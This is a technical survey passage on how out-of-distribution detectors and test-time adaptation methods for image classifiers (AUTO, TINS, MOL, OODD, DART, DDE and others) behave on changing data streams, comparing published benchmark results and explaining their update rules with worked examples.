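Yang and colleagues tested AUTO on two kinds of outliers in succession, using a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The first outliers came from LSUN-Resize, a set of scene photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, and the second from Places365. AUTO was the only method that updated the model's weights during the test.

| Detector | FPR95 on LSUN-Resize (first) | FPR95 on Places365 (second) |
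|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.87% | 80.81% |
| Outlier Exposure | 75.91% | 63.36% |
| WOODS | 24.34% | 75.87% |
| AUTO | 0.74% | 51.75% |

AUTO could keep learning after the stream changed, unlike WOODS, whose only training outliers were LSUN-Resize images. AUTO's in-distribution accuracy was 78.02% in the first phase and 77.42% in the second, compared with 77.51% without updates, which shows no sign of serious forgetting.

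It is less clear whether learning from LSUN-Resize first helped or hurt detection on Places365. Yang and colleagues conclude that it helped, because AUTO's FPR95 on Places365 alone was higher, at 52.35%. But that figure comes from the softmax score, and the first phase may have used the energy score. Its 0.74% on LSUN-Resize matches AUTO's separate result with energy, while softmax gave 0.70%. If the second phase also used energy, the right baseline is AUTO's energy result on Places365 alone, 46.27%, and learning from LSUN-Resize first raised FPR95 by about 5.5 points.

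AUTO's outlier margin is one possible cause. When an input scores below the margin, AUTO updates the margin as well as the weights:

new margin = (M · m + s) / (M + 1)

where m is the current margin, s is the input's score and M is the number of suspected outliers so far. Since s is always below m here, the margin can fall but never rise. Suppose it has dropped from 0.96 to 0.60 by the time horses replace trams. A horse that the network takes for a bus with 70% probability would have triggered an update at the start of the stream, but now it doesn't.

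Two phases cannot show much about longer streams. The test never returns to LSUN-Resize, so we don't know whether AUTO could still detect the first outliers after learning from the second. Both outlier sets show scenes, so the change is fairly mild. The frozen network's accuracy was also 77.51% in both phases, the same as on the full CIFAR-100 test set. This suggests that both phases used the same 10,000 ID images. If so, AUTO may have trained on some of them before the second phase began.

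TINS has been through a harder test, with four kinds of outliers in four different orders. Yang, Feng and colleagues kept the learned phrases throughout instead of clearing them between OOD sets. Average FPR95 rose from 6.72% with a separate stream for each set to 14.11%. They then added a buffer, which brought it down to 9.60%. The effect depended on what came before:

| Outliers | FPR95 when first in the stream | FPR95 later, no buffer | FPR95 later, with buffer | FPR95 of NegLabel's fixed list |
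|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, after iNaturalist and SUN | 12.73% | 13.68% | 12.29% | 35.59% |
| SUN, after textures and iNaturalist | 3.84% | 20.16% | 6.51% | 20.53% |
| iNaturalist, after SUN, Places and textures | 0.21% | 3.49% | 0.91% | 1.91% |
| Textures, after iNaturalist, SUN and Places | 10.09% | 37.18% | 22.84% | 43.56% |

The switch from SUN to Places, another set of scenes, did almost no harm. When SUN followed textures and iNaturalist, TINS without the buffer lost nearly all its advantage over a fixed list. When iNaturalist came last in the stream, TINS without the buffer did worse than the fixed list, so the phrases it had learned from earlier outliers hurt detection more than they helped.

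TINS stores up to 2,000 learned phrases. Once this bank is full, TINS adds a new phrase only if it is less similar to the known classes than the most similar phrase already stored. This is a problem when the stream changes, because the rule doesn't favor phrases that fit the current outliers over phrases that fit outliers from an hour ago.

The buffer loosens this rule. It collects phrases displaced from the bank and new ones that never got in, but they don't affect the scores while they wait. When the buffer holds 2,000 phrases, TINS adds the half that least resembles the known classes to the 2,000 in the bank, then keeps a random 2,000 of these 3,000. Each old phrase has a 2/3 chance of staying in each draw, so about 20% of them are left after four draws, even if no better phrase has displaced any.

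This makes room for new outliers but drops useful phrases at random. If the old outliers return, TINS may have to learn them again. The published orders show each OOD set only once, so they don't measure this effect. When each OOD set had its own stream, the buffer made no real difference (6.72% with it and 6.68% without).

### New conditions for the known classes

When the known classes start to look different, updates can teach the model to reject them as outliers. AUTO did this with corrupted CIFAR-100 images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images, the frozen network accepted 85.4% of the corrupted ones, but with AUTO's updates it accepted only 5.6%. A camera with the same problem would reject nearly every vehicle in fog. Yang and colleagues argue, fairly, that OOD detection methods were never meant to handle covariate shift, but outdoor cameras can't avoid such shifts.

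Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, made such changes the subject of their tests. In their setting, the ID and OOD distributions both shift over time, and each step is small:

d(D_t, D_{t+1}) < ε

where d is some distance between distributions and ε is a small number. The small steps can add up to a large change, as they do when day turns into night. A sudden change, such as a new camera, falls outside this definition.

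Their method, MOL, practices adapting before deployment. It splits the network into a feature extractor, a small adapter and a classifier. In training, an inner loop takes a sequence of ten changed conditions and updates the adapter and classifier for each in turn. An outer loop then changes the feature extractor so that these quick updates work better next time. In use, the extractor stays fixed and only the adapter and classifier change, with the loss

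L = L_ce + L_d + λ · L_ood

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the original labeled training images. The second measures the distance between the network's average outputs for the new images and for the training images, so minimizing it makes the outputs for foggy buses more like those for clear ones. The third trains the classifier to give artificial outliers lower energy scores than the new ID images. MOL creates these outliers by fitting a bell curve to the features of each known class and sampling points from its unlikely edges.

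The tests used rotated handwritten digits and corrupted CIFAR images. For the digits, MOL practiced on rotations of up to 60 degrees and then had to cope with rotations from 120 to 174 degrees. Wu, Lu and colleagues compared it with the energy score on a network that didn't adapt and on one whose classifier they fine-tuned at each step with the first two losses:

| ID data | Method | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
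|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | No adaptation | 25.6% | 95.1% | 24.4% |
| Rotated digits | Fine-tuned classifier | 28.3% | 93.8% | 29.8% |
| Rotated digits | MOL | 35.6% | 97.7% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | No adaptation | 38.5% | 57.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Fine-tuned classifier | 52.9% | 62.9% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MOL | 64.1% | 70.6% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | No adaptation | 27.8% | 54.7% | 93.9% |
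| CIFAR-100-C | Fine-tuned classifier | 41.4% | 60.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MOL | 57.4% | 66.3% | 88.9% |

MOL improves both classification and detection, which few of the methods in earlier sections do under changed conditions. But the results are still too weak for most uses. MOL misclassified nearly two thirds of the digits. On the corrupted photographs, it wrongly accepted more than 85% of outliers, which came from related classes and had the same corruptions.

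Detection and classification accuracy also trade off during training. When MOL began using artificial outliers a third of the way through training, FPR95 on rotated letters was 7.4% and ID accuracy was 28.7%. Starting two thirds of the way through raised these to 13.9% and 35.6%. Wu, Lu and colleagues chose the later start, arguing that good detection is meaningless if the network can no longer classify its known classes. An operator who mostly needs to reject out-of-distribution inputs might prefer the earlier start.

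A stronger reservation is that MOL gets 100 images for each new condition, all of them ID. A camera's stream would include trams, and the term L_d would then pull them towards the known classes. An operator would need a person or a reliable filter to pick out the ID images, which is the task the detector is supposed to do. The test sequences are also short, with ten steps of 100 images each. A camera that takes 25 images a second would produce that many in 40 seconds.

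### Runs of one class and bursts of outliers

A stream can be balanced over a day and still contain long stretches with only one class, which cause trouble for methods that use batch statistics. Suppose one channel responds to a row of windows and has the value 1 for buses and 0 for cars and trucks. In a batch with equal numbers of each class, the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so normalization gives buses a value of about 1.4 and the others about −0.7. If a convoy fills the batch with buses, the mean is 1 and normalization gives every bus a value of 0, removing the feature that identified them.

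Some losses add to the problem. UniEnt, for instance, includes a term that favours predictions spread across classes when averaged over the batch. In a convoy of buses, every vehicle has the same correct label, so this term pushes the network towards wrong ones. The harm depends on the term's weight and the convoy's length.

AUTO should handle such runs better. It doesn't need batches, and its memory keeps one image of every class, so each update still includes a car and a truck even after a long run of buses.

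The adaptive cut-offs in AdaND and TTL use only the last 512 scores, which cover about 20 seconds at 25 frames a second. If no outlier appears for that long, they start to reject valid inputs, even on a road where outliers such as trams are common over the day. An operator who knows the long-run share of outliers may still not know whether the last 20 seconds contained any.

TINS and AUTO both did worse on streams where outliers were rare, but the OOD share stayed the same within each stream. These results are therefore only indirect evidence of how a network that has adapted to one share would perform if the share suddenly changed.

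AUTO's rules suggest that if 1,000 outliers pass during a parade and each triggers an update, the network will take 2,000 gradient steps in quick succession. Few ID images arrive in the meantime to refresh the memory, and the outlier margin keeps falling. After the parade, most inputs below the margin are likely to be valid again, but the network has just been trained for 2,000 steps to lower its confidence.

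### Falling scores and fixed thresholds

Yang and colleagues note that the confidence scores of all inputs fall as a network trains on outliers. AUTO lowers its outlier margin to match, but not the separate threshold for rejecting inputs. If the operator sets that threshold before deployment and doesn't change it, the detector will reject more and more valid inputs.

Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold accepts 95% of them, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. If updates lower every ID score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations below the new mean, and the detector accepts 87% of ID inputs. If they lower every score by one standard deviation, it accepts 74%.

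FPR95 doesn't measure this loss and can even improve when it occurs. For example, if outlier scores have the same spread as ID scores and a mean two standard deviations lower, the detector accepts 36% of outliers at the original threshold. If updates then lower ID scores by half a standard deviation and outlier scores by one and a half, FPR95 drops from 36% to 9% when the threshold is recomputed. With the old threshold, the detector accepts 3% of outliers but rejects 13% of ID inputs instead of 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common outliers are, and they are rare on most roads.

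AUTO also adds fewer new ID images to its memory as scores fall, because the margin for admitting them stays fixed. As a result, it may still be training on afternoon images at dusk.

A gradual fall in scores can also make a detector look better in tests. For example, a detector could learn nothing and just subtract a little more from the score with every input. If all ID inputs come before all outliers, the outliers get lower scores only because they come later, and FPR95 reaches zero if the stream is long enough.

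Yang, Feng and colleagues tested TINS in this order and in reverse. Its average FPR95 was 3.55% with the ID images first and 5.57% with the outliers first. For InterNeg, the figures were 4.08% and 9.11%. Both methods did better with the ID images first, as expected if scores fall over the stream. But both did worse in a shuffled stream (6.72% for TINS and 14.04% for InterNeg) than with the outliers first, so falling scores cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the phrases improve when TINS learns from a long run of real outliers uninterrupted by ID images. Yang, Feng and colleagues take the results as evidence that TINS is robust to the order of the stream. TINS did keep its lead over InterNeg and NegLabel in both orders, but the tests didn't measure how many ID images a fixed threshold would have rejected.

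An operator could periodically recompute the threshold by scoring a few hundred stored, labeled ID images with the current weights and setting the threshold so that 95% of them pass. These images should not include the ones in AUTO's memory, whose scores stay high because AUTO trains on them. Recomputing the threshold this way corrects for changes in the network but not in the input images, so if the stored images show buses in sunshine, the threshold will be too high for buses in fog.

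The other obvious way is to reject a fixed share of the stream, such as the 10% of inputs with the lowest scores. This needs no labels and follows any drift, but it fails when the OOD share changes. On a day without outliers, it rejects 10% of valid inputs. During a parade, when 50 of every 100 inputs are outliers, it can reject only 10, so it accepts at least 80% of the outliers even if the ranking is perfect.

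### Collapse on long streams

Even when each update does little harm, the errors can build up, because wrong pseudo-labels lead to more wrong pseudo-labels. In the worst case, called collapse, the network assigns every input to one of only a few classes.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested the leading adaptation methods on streams of millions of ImageNet pictures in which one corruption gradually turns into another. Every method except EATA ended up less accurate than a network that never adapted. Some of the methods that failed had been designed to prevent collapse. Shorter tests had missed the problem because the methods did well at first.

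In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2024), Hoang, Vo and Do ran the same sequence of conditions repeatedly. When accuracy falls over an ordinary long stream, the updates may have damaged the network, or the later pictures may be harder. Repeating the conditions separates these explanations. If accuracy on the same fog is lower on the tenth visit than on the first, the updates must have damaged the network.

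Both studies concern covariate shift, and their streams contain only known classes. The same design would work well for OOD detection. AUTO could be run on a stream whose outliers are trams, then horses, then trams again, for many rounds, measuring ID accuracy and the share of ID inputs accepted at a fixed threshold in each round. A fall in either measure, or a rise in the share of trams accepted, would be hard to attribute to the images themselves. AUTO has been tested with two kinds of outliers and TINS with four, but both tests stop just before any kind would return.

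### Resets and other ways to hold weights back

RDumb, a deliberately simple method from the paper of the same name by Press and colleagues, updates the network by entropy minimization on selected images and restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates. It did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. Errors can build up for at most 1,000 updates, which is about 43 minutes if a camera takes 25 images a second and the network updates on batches of 64.

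A reset also discards whatever the network has learned correctly. If it comes during a foggy morning, the network has to adapt to the fog again. AUTO takes two steps per suspected outlier, so 1,000 updates cover only 500 of them, while its tests on CIFAR-100 usually had about 10,000 outliers to learn from. An operator would also have to reset AUTO's margin. The original weights give higher scores, so if the margin has already fallen and isn't reset, AUTO might find hardly any outliers to learn from.

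CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues introduced in 2022, spreads the reset over time. After each update it picks a small random share of the weights and restores them to their original values. It also takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly moving average of the weights, which changes less than the network that it is training. To see what random restoring does, suppose that every update moves a weight by the same small amount δ in the same direction, and that each weight has a probability p of being restored after each update. The average distance from the original value then settles at

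δ · (1 − p)/p

With p at 1%, that is 99δ, however long the stream. With a full reset every 1,000 updates, the distance grows to 1,000δ before each reset and averages about 500δ. Random restoring avoids sudden jumps in accuracy, but it erases useful changes as fast as harmful ones. It also doesn't guarantee stability, since a distance of 99δ may be too much for some networks. CoTTA was among the methods that did worse than no adaptation on the long streams that Press and colleagues tested.

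EATA holds some weights back more than others. It adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

L = L_ent + β · Σ_i ω_i · (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight i, and ω_i measures how strongly the network's predictions on ID images depend on it. If the entropy loss keeps pushing a weight with a constant gradient g, the weight stops g/(2βω_i) away from its original value. Doubling ω_i halves this distance. The drawbacks are that EATA needs some ID images to compute ω before it starts, and that it keeps important weights near their original values even when new conditions require them to change.

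Although EATA works well on long streams, it lost a lot of accuracy when Gong and colleagues tested it on streams with outliers. Its penalty limits how far the weights can move, but the entropy loss was pushing them in a harmful direction, and changes within that limit can still make a network much less accurate.

Hoang, Vo and Do propose PeTTA, which adjusts how strongly the weights are pulled back towards their original values. It tracks how far the features of each class have moved from those of the original network. The further they move, the more PeTTA slows the updates and strengthens the pull. This seems better than resetting on a schedule, because PeTTA acts when there is a sign of trouble. But a large change in conditions also moves the features, so PeTTA may limit adaptation when it is most needed. It also requires statistics from the original network.

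AUTO already has two similar safeguards, its memory of ID images and its consistency loss. They protect the predicted class but don't keep the scores of new ID inputs at their original level, so an AUTO network could keep its accuracy over a long stream and still reject a growing share of valid inputs. Ending the updates early would prevent both kinds of damage, but the detector could then no longer learn from new outliers.

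### A fresh start for every image

The most cautious approach is to discard each update after use, as *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) does for road scenes. It adapts the original weights to each image, labels the image's pixels, and then restores the original weights, so errors can't build up from one image to the next.

For each image, ATTA first estimates whether conditions have changed. At every batch normalization layer it compares the mean and standard deviation of the current features with the values stored in training. It adds up the differences over all layers and converts the sum into a probability P of changed conditions. The layer then uses a mixture of both means:

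mean = P · (mean of this image) + (1 − P) · (mean from training)

It mixes the variances in the same way. If a channel averages 3 in the current image and averaged 1 in training, a P of 0.8 gives a mixed mean of 2.6 and a P of 0.1 gives 1.2. It therefore uses mostly the image's own statistics when the image is foggy and mostly the training statistics when it is clear.

ATTA then fits two bell curves to the pixels' OOD scores and uses them to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an unknown object. It gives pixels with a probability below 0.3 the pseudo-label "known" and those above 0.6 the pseudo-label "unknown", and leaves out the rest. A single gradient step on the final classification block makes the network more confident about both groups.

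Gao, Yan and He measured detection and classification together, on street scenes with and without added fog, blur and color changes. The base detector was PEBAL, which had trained on outliers beforehand. "Overlap" in the table is mean intersection over union for the known classes:

| Method | AUROC, original scenes | AUROC, corrupted scenes | Overlap, original scenes | Overlap, corrupted scenes |
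|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, no updates | 99.61% | 67.63% | 87.52% | 58.83% |
| PEBAL with Tent | 99.04% | 98.93% | 81.66% | 84.07% |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 99.66% | 99.21% | 87.44% | 85.64% |

Tent also restarted for every image in this test. It repaired most of the damage from corruption but lost nearly 6 points of overlap on uncorrupted scenes. ATTA lost only 0.08 points there, presumably because its estimate of P left the normalization of those scenes almost unchanged. This may be ATTA's most useful property for a stream in which fog comes and goes, because it loses almost no overlap when the fog lifts.

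Gao, Yan and He also tested ATTA with its weights carried over from one image to the next. They used Road Anomaly, a collection of 60 pictures from the internet with animals, rocks and other unexpected things on roads. Studies of road scenes usually define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when the detector finds 95% of the unknown ones, so lower is still better.

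| Updates to PEBAL | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.63% | 44.58% |
| Continued from image to image, first order | 87.19% | 67.88% |
| Continued from image to image, second order | 89.09% | 50.77% |
| Fresh start for every two images | 89.57% | 39.99% |
| Fresh start for every image | 92.11% | 33.59% |

Continued updates made FPR95 worse than no updates within 60 images, and changing only the order of the images shifted it by 17 points. Average precision, which depends mostly on the pixels that the detector flags most confidently, was still 57% to 58% with continued updates, compared with 45% without updates and 59% with fresh starts. Continued updates apparently mainly hurt detection of the unknown pixels that were hardest to find.

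Gao, Yan and He attribute the result to how little the 60 pictures have in common. Successive frames from one camera are much more alike, so the previous frame's weights might be a better starting point there than the original ones, but Road Anomaly can't be used to test this.

Resetting the weights for each image works for segmentation because a single image holds a lot of data. The scenes in the timing test are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so each contains about two million pixels, and often both known and unknown objects. AUTO produces only one score per image, and it scores each image before learning from it, so its updates can only help with later images. Resetting its weights after every image would therefore remove the entire benefit.

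Starting fresh on each image also means that ATTA has to adapt every time, even when the weather hasn't changed for hours. On an older GPU, ATTA took 2.7 seconds per scene, compared with 1.2 seconds without updates and 5.1 seconds for Tent. Most of the extra time was spent checking whether conditions had changed. If the operator knows that conditions are stable, ATTA can check once and reuse the result, which cuts the time to 1.5 seconds. Since no image depends on the update for the one before, several processors can work on different images at once, which isn't possible for a method whose weights carry over from one input to the next.

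## Adapting the detector without backpropagation

Some detectors learn from the stream without changing any weights. They store features of past inputs or keep running statistics about them. This takes only forward passes and some extra arithmetic, and it cannot cause forgetting in the network.

### Remembering suspected outliers

AdaODD, the memory-based detector by Zhang and colleagues, starts with the features of the training images, each scaled to length 1. For a new image with features z, it finds the k nearest stored vectors z_i and computes

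S(x) = − (1/k) Σ_i s_i · ‖z − z_i‖

The scale s_i is 1 for ID vectors and a larger constant κ for vectors from suspected outliers. The detector rejects the image if S(x) is below a threshold λ.

Without κ, storing outliers would make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues give an example with k = 1 and λ = −1, ignoring the scaling to length 1. An outlier at (2, 2) whose nearest stored vector is (1, 1) scores −1.41, so the detector rejects it. If the memory also holds a similar outlier at (2.5, 2.5), the nearest distance falls to 0.71. The detector then accepts the outlier at (2, 2) if κ = 1, but rejects it if κ = 2, because the score is −1.41 again.

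Multiplying the distance works less well for very close matches. At a distance of 0.1, κ would have to exceed 10. An exact copy of a stored outlier scores 0, the highest possible value, whatever κ is. A camera that takes many nearly identical pictures of one tram could run into this problem.

AdaODD uses a margin γ of at least 1 to keep doubtful inputs out of the memory. It stores an input as OOD if its score is below γλ and as ID if its score is above λ/γ. With λ = −0.5 and γ = 1.2, it does not store inputs that score between −0.6 and −0.42. The published algorithm never deletes an entry, so the memory grows with the stream.

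OODD, the dictionary method from 2025, limits the memory and subtracts similarities instead of scaling distances. Its score is

S(x) = c_K(x, ID dictionary) − c_5(x, OOD dictionary)

where c_K is the K-th largest cosine similarity between the image's features and the entries of a dictionary. A tram with values of 0.7 for the ID dictionary and 0.9 for the OOD dictionary scores −0.2, while a bus with 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.5. A close match with a stored outlier now always lowers the score.

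The OOD dictionary is a priority queue that ranks its entries by their similarity to the ID dictionary. When the queue is full, a new feature replaces the most similar entry only if the new feature is less similar to the ID dictionary than that entry. For example, if the entries have similarities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, a new feature with 0.50 replaces the 0.60 entry, but one with 0.65 is not added.

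On CIFAR-100 with far outliers, *OODD* reports an FPR95 of 24.7%, compared with 53.7% for a detector that uses only distances to training features. In-distribution accuracy was 77.25% for every method compared, since none of them changed the classifier's predictions. The gain was much smaller for near outliers on CIFAR-100 (57.0% against 61.2%), and on ImageNet-1k OODD did slightly worse than the simpler detector on near outliers (71.4% against 70.9%).

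OODD also has trouble when one kind of outlier follows another, though it kept some advantage in every order tested. These are its FPR95 values on CIFAR-100:

| Outliers | First in the stream | Second | Third | Without OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.3% | 42.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Places365 | 50.6% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| House numbers | 8.1% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 51.8% |

Like the phrase bank in TINS, the queue ignores the age of its entries, so old outliers can keep out new ones.

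When outliers are rare, the queue fills mostly with ID features. If the stream has contained only 100 outliers, a 2,048-feature queue that started empty will hold at least 1,948 ID features once full. Tests in *OODD* showed that very large queues collect more ID features and detect outliers less well. The same process appears in Balachandran's self-poisoning results. OODD starts with artificial outliers made from low-confidence crops of training images, but these help only while they look less like ID data than the new arrivals do.

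### Correcting scores and re-estimating statistics

RTL, Fan's method from 2024, looks for a linear relation between the features in the stream and an existing detector's scores. Let s_i be the original score of image i and z_i its features. A regression chooses weights w and a constant b that minimize

Σ_i (s_i − b − wᵀz_i)²

The corrected score is b + wᵀz_i. These weights belong to the regression, so the classifier stays as it was.

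Suppose two buses have scores of 8 and 9, two trams have scores of 4 and 9, and the only feature is whether the picture shows rails. The regression gives pictures without rails a score of 8.5 and pictures with rails 6.5. The tram that scored 9 now ranks below both buses, because the regression averages its score with the other tram's 4. But if the original detector gave trams higher scores than buses on average, the regression would repeat that mistake.

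Published results for this approach are mixed. On uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95 of 64.1% for RTL and 80.4% for the maximum softmax probability. On corrupted images, the figures were 86.7% and 89.2%, which reduced RTL's advantage from 16.3 percentage points to 2.5. In the CIFAR-100 tests in *OODD*, the extended version RTL++ had an FPR95 of 67.1% on far outliers, worse than the 56.7% for using the largest logit.

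RTL++ is also slow because it solves a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It took 82 seconds to score the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 4 seconds for OODD and 1.2 seconds for using the largest logit as the score. These times leave out the image encoder, so the relative difference would be smaller in a complete system.

Miao, Pang and colleagues introduced DODA (dynamic outlier distribution adaptation) in 2024 for training data in which some classes are much rarer than others. It starts with a distribution estimated from auxiliary outliers and adapts it during use with inputs that it predicts to be OOD. The simplest way to re-estimate a statistic from a stream is a running mean, like the one AUTO uses for its outlier margin. Suppose auxiliary outliers received an average probability of 40% for "bus", but the trams in the stream receive 90%. The mean rises, and a detector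 that uses it can become more likely to flag inputs confidently classified as "bus". Buses mistaken for outliers can also wrongly raise the mean. Each new input changes a plain running mean less as the count grows, so after 1,000 trams, 100 horses change it very little.

### DART: two prototypes that move with the stream

AdaODD and OODD compare each input with features of clear training images, which is a problem when fog shifts the features of all inputs. DART, by Lee and colleagues, instead keeps two prototypes, the average feature vectors of suspected ID images and suspected outliers, and updates both as conditions change. The line between the prototypes gives the direction that separates the two groups.

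With d_ID and d_OOD as the distances from an image's features to the two prototypes, the score is

R(x) = d_OOD / (d_ID + d_OOD)

A bus whose features are at a distance of 2 from the ID prototype and 6 from the OOD prototype scores 0.75. If fog moves its features so that both distances are 5, the score drops to 0.5. If both prototypes then move by the same amount as the bus's features, the score returns to 0.75.

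For the first batch, DART splits the images by maximum softmax probability, using the variance-based cut-off that AdaND and TTL also use, and averages the features on each side. For each later batch it does the following:

1. It scores the images with the prototypes from the previous batch.
2. It splits the batch with the same kind of cut-off, now applied to R(x).
3. It drops images that are unusually far from their assigned prototype.
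4. It averages the remaining features in each group and updates both prototypes:

new prototype = 0.8 · old prototype + 0.2 · batch average

After ten batches, the old prototype's weight has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With batches of 200 images and a camera that takes 25 pictures a second, ten batches take 80 seconds. Except at the start, the detector would not have to wait for a full batch before scoring an image, because each score uses the previous prototypes.

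DART repeats this at several layers of the network and averages their scores. Lee and colleagues found that noise did more damage in later layers, while some kinds of blur did more in earlier ones, so no single layer worked for all corruptions.

DART can also label the two prototypes the wrong way round. If the first split puts most trams in the ID group, later batches can preserve the error. Every ten batches, DART therefore computes a reference vector from images with high softmax probabilities. It swaps the prototypes if the ID prototype is more than twice as far from this reference as the OOD prototype and its direction is less similar to the reference's. On corrupted house numbers with CIFAR-100, this check raised AUROC from 71.8% to 79.8%.

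### How DART handles changing conditions

In the main tests, Lee and colleagues applied the same corruption to ID images and outliers, with equal numbers of each. The results are averages over 15 corruptions and five OOD sets. "Nearest neighbors" is a detector that uses distances to training features:

| Detector | FPR95, ImageNet-C | AUROC, ImageNet-C | FPR95, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
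| Maximum softmax probability | 71.6% | 72.8% | 89.2% | 61.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 95.6% | 37.8% | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| ODIN | 59.3% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 64.5% |
| RTL | 63.8% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 62.3% |
| OODD | 67.6% | 73.7% | 54.4% | 83.6% |
| DART | 19.2% | 89.1% | 52.7% | 77.7% |

DART does far better than the others on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, it has a slightly lower FPR95 than OODD but a clearly lower AUROC. The nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC on ImageNet-C is below chance, so corrupted ID images were often farther from the training features than the outliers were.

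Each of these streams had only one corruption and one OOD set. Lee and colleagues also tested streams in which the corruption or the kind of outlier changed, and DART's AUROC fluctuated only modestly when it did. With all 15 corruptions mixed in every batch, its AUROC was 92.7% with a ResNet-50. With five kinds of outlier mixed together, AUROC fell to 68.1%, probably because one average cannot represent such different images well.

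Lee and colleagues computed AUROC and FPR95 separately for each batch of 200 images and averaged the results. This makes changing streams easier, because scores can drift between batches without affecting either measure. The same drift would affect a deployed system with a fixed threshold. In one test, they pooled the scores from a whole stream, and DART processed images one at a time after a warm-up on 200 images. AUROC on Places was 76.1%, compared with 96.3% for the batch version. Some of this gap may come from the pooling and some from learning from single images.

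DART also needs enough outliers to place their prototype. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, FPR95 was 14.3% when half the images were outliers, 23.0% when a fifth were, and 68.6% when a tenth were. Starting with five balanced batches and then moving the prototypes more slowly lowered the last figure to 14.0%, and gave an FPR95 of 30.2% even with 1% outliers. But those five batches contain 500 outliers. DART doesn't use their labels, but an operator would have to know which images are outliers to balance the batches.

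The worst failure occurred when ID images had the strongest corruption and outliers the mildest. AUROC was 0.29%, meaning that DART rated almost every outlier as more likely to be ID than almost every actual ID image. The check for swapped prototypes relies on softmax probabilities, and Lee and colleagues suspect that these were misleading too, because the classifier was less confident about the ID images than about the outliers. They consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all images come from the same environment. It could still happen on a road if a tram passes close to the camera while the buses are far away in the fog.

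AUTO's collapse on corrupted CIFAR-100 images seems to have had the same cause, since that test apparently corrupted only the in-distribution images. Although only AUTO updates weights, both AUTO and DART rely on the network's confidence to decide which group of inputs is in-distribution.

### What these methods cost

Lee and colleagues counted the extra arithmetic and stored data for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The percentages are relative to one forward pass for the batch:

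| Detector | Extra arithmetic per batch | Share of a forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.29 GFLOPs | 0.02% | 0.04 MB |
| RTL | 58.96 GFLOPs | 3.6% | 16.8 MB |
| OODD | 526.55 GFLOPs | 32.2% | 5,266 MB |
| Nearest neighbors | 1,049.53 GFLOPs | 64.2% | 10,495 MB |

A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. DART needs little memory because it stores only two vectors for each of five layers, 9,680 numbers in all. OODD compares each image with an ID dictionary of features from half of the ImageNet training set. Its queue of suspected outliers takes up very little memory, so a smaller ID dictionary would save most of the memory OODD uses.

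Lee and colleagues argue that weight updates add latency and can reduce in-distribution accuracy on changing streams. DART's low computational overhead supports the claim about latency, but none of the detectors in their comparison updates the network's weights. Their tests therefore don't show whether DART detects outliers better than AUTO would on the same streams.

### Changing the predicted class without changing the weights

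*Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same task as AdaND, which is to classify ID images correctly while rejecting outliers. Its method, DDE, keeps CLIP frozen and uses no backpropagation. DDE estimates two sets of distributions from the stream, one to improve classification and one to improve detection.

DDE first scores each image by its similarity to the class names and to NegLabel's negative labels. It treats scores of at least 0.75 as ID and scores below 0.25 as OOD, and learns nothing from the rest. For every class it then fits two multidimensional bell curves to features of suspected ID images. The "inclusion" curve describes images for which the class is CLIP's top choice, and the "exclusion" curve describes images for which it is CLIP's second choice. For a curve with mean μ and covariance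 matrix Σ, the fit of an image with features x is

f(x) = μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ + constant

The new logit for class k combines these fits with CLIP's own similarity:

cos(x, t_k)/τ + α · (f_k^in(x) − 0.5 · f_k^ex(x))

If CLIP often confuses trucks with buses, the exclusion curve for "bus" describes trucks for which "bus" was the second choice. Subtracting how well an image fits that curve makes DDE less likely to call such a truck a bus.

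The weight α is meant to stay low until DDE has processed enough images. It equals 0.005 times the number of images so far, up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches after only 200 images. By then, at least 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have not been the top prediction for any image. A slower increase might be safer at the start of a stream.

For detection, DDE keeps 500 of 10,000 negative labels. It ranks each label by

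average similarity to suspected outliers − average similarity to suspected ID images

On a road camera, "asphalt" would fit trams and buses about equally well and would rank low, while "rails" would rank high.

On a stream of ImageNet images alone, DDE raised accuracy from CLIP's 66.6% to 71.1%. With outliers from SUN mixed in, Zhu and colleagues counted a rejected ID image as an error, as in the AdaND tests:

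| Detector | ID images accepted and classified correctly | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| AdaND | 61.3% | 89.4% |
| DDE | 65.6% | 96.3% |

DDE also helped on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that ImageNet classifiers often get wrong. It accepted and correctly classified 48.5% of ID images, compared with 34.2% for frozen CLIP and 43.4% for AdaND. Class predictions can therefore change even when the weights stay frozen. But images assigned to the wrong class can distort that class's curves and make later predictions worse, which cannot happen with OODD or DART.

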